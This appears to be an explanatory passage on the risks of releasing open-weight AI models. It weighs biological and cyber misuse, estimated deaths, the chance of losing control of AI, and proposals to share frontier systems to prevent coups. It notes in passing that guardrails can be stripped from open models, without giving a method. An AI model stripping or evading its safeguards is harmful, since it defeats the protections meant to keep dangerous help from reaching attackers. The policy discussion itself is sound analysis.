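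Companies that sell access to a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can cut off a customer who misuses it. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, neither safeguard is reliable. Semafor noted of Kimi K3 that anyone can remove the guardrails from an open model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that open models undermine most of the defences that companies such as Anthropic propose for their own systems. The researcher who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous abilities wrote in Lawfare that people can no longer count on AI being too weak to be dangerous, and asked what would happen if a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" became widely available.

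So every fall in the cost of a capable model makes AI power less concentrated but misuse harder to control. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a single AI developer would have no rivals to race against and that fewer people could get at dangerous technology, but it argues that the struggle to become that developer could itself make everyone more reckless.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives a very uncertain estimate that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year on average. It still favours releasing them, because it argues that open models reduce larger dangers later on, above all people losing control of AI. Nobody can measure either side of that comparison, so a reader who doubts that open models help much against loss of control should conclude the opposite.

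Astral Codex Ten argues that the decision about open models can wait, because a government that sees a small disaster will react quickly and probably ban them altogether. Such a disaster might be an expensive wave of hacking or an attack that kills one or two people. It should come before a catastrophe, since AI should make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Astral Codex Ten admits that the main weakness in this reasoning is that biological attacks are rare and AI improves fast, so there may be no attempt between the mild stage and the catastrophic one.

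Astral Codex Ten also points out that most people with an open model "can use it but not improve upon it", since improving it takes compute. Open models therefore spread the ability to misuse current AI more widely than the ability to build better AI. This is a bad combination for cybersecurity, because a criminal hacker needs only the finished model, while a country or company that wants to compete with the leaders also needs the chips.

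Much depends on how long dangerous abilities stay exclusive. *Moonshot's Red Queen* argues that after Kimi K3, laboratories and governments have to ask how they should act if an ability will be public in two months. A company with a new model that is very good at hacking can use the time before others catch up to help them prepare, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. To protect against coups, Forethought and 80,000 Hours similarly want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent parties, so that no single group has exclusive access. 80,000 Hours suggests including legislatures and auditors. It also proposes building data centres in democracies outside the United States, which would spread the ability to run many copies as well as the models themselves.
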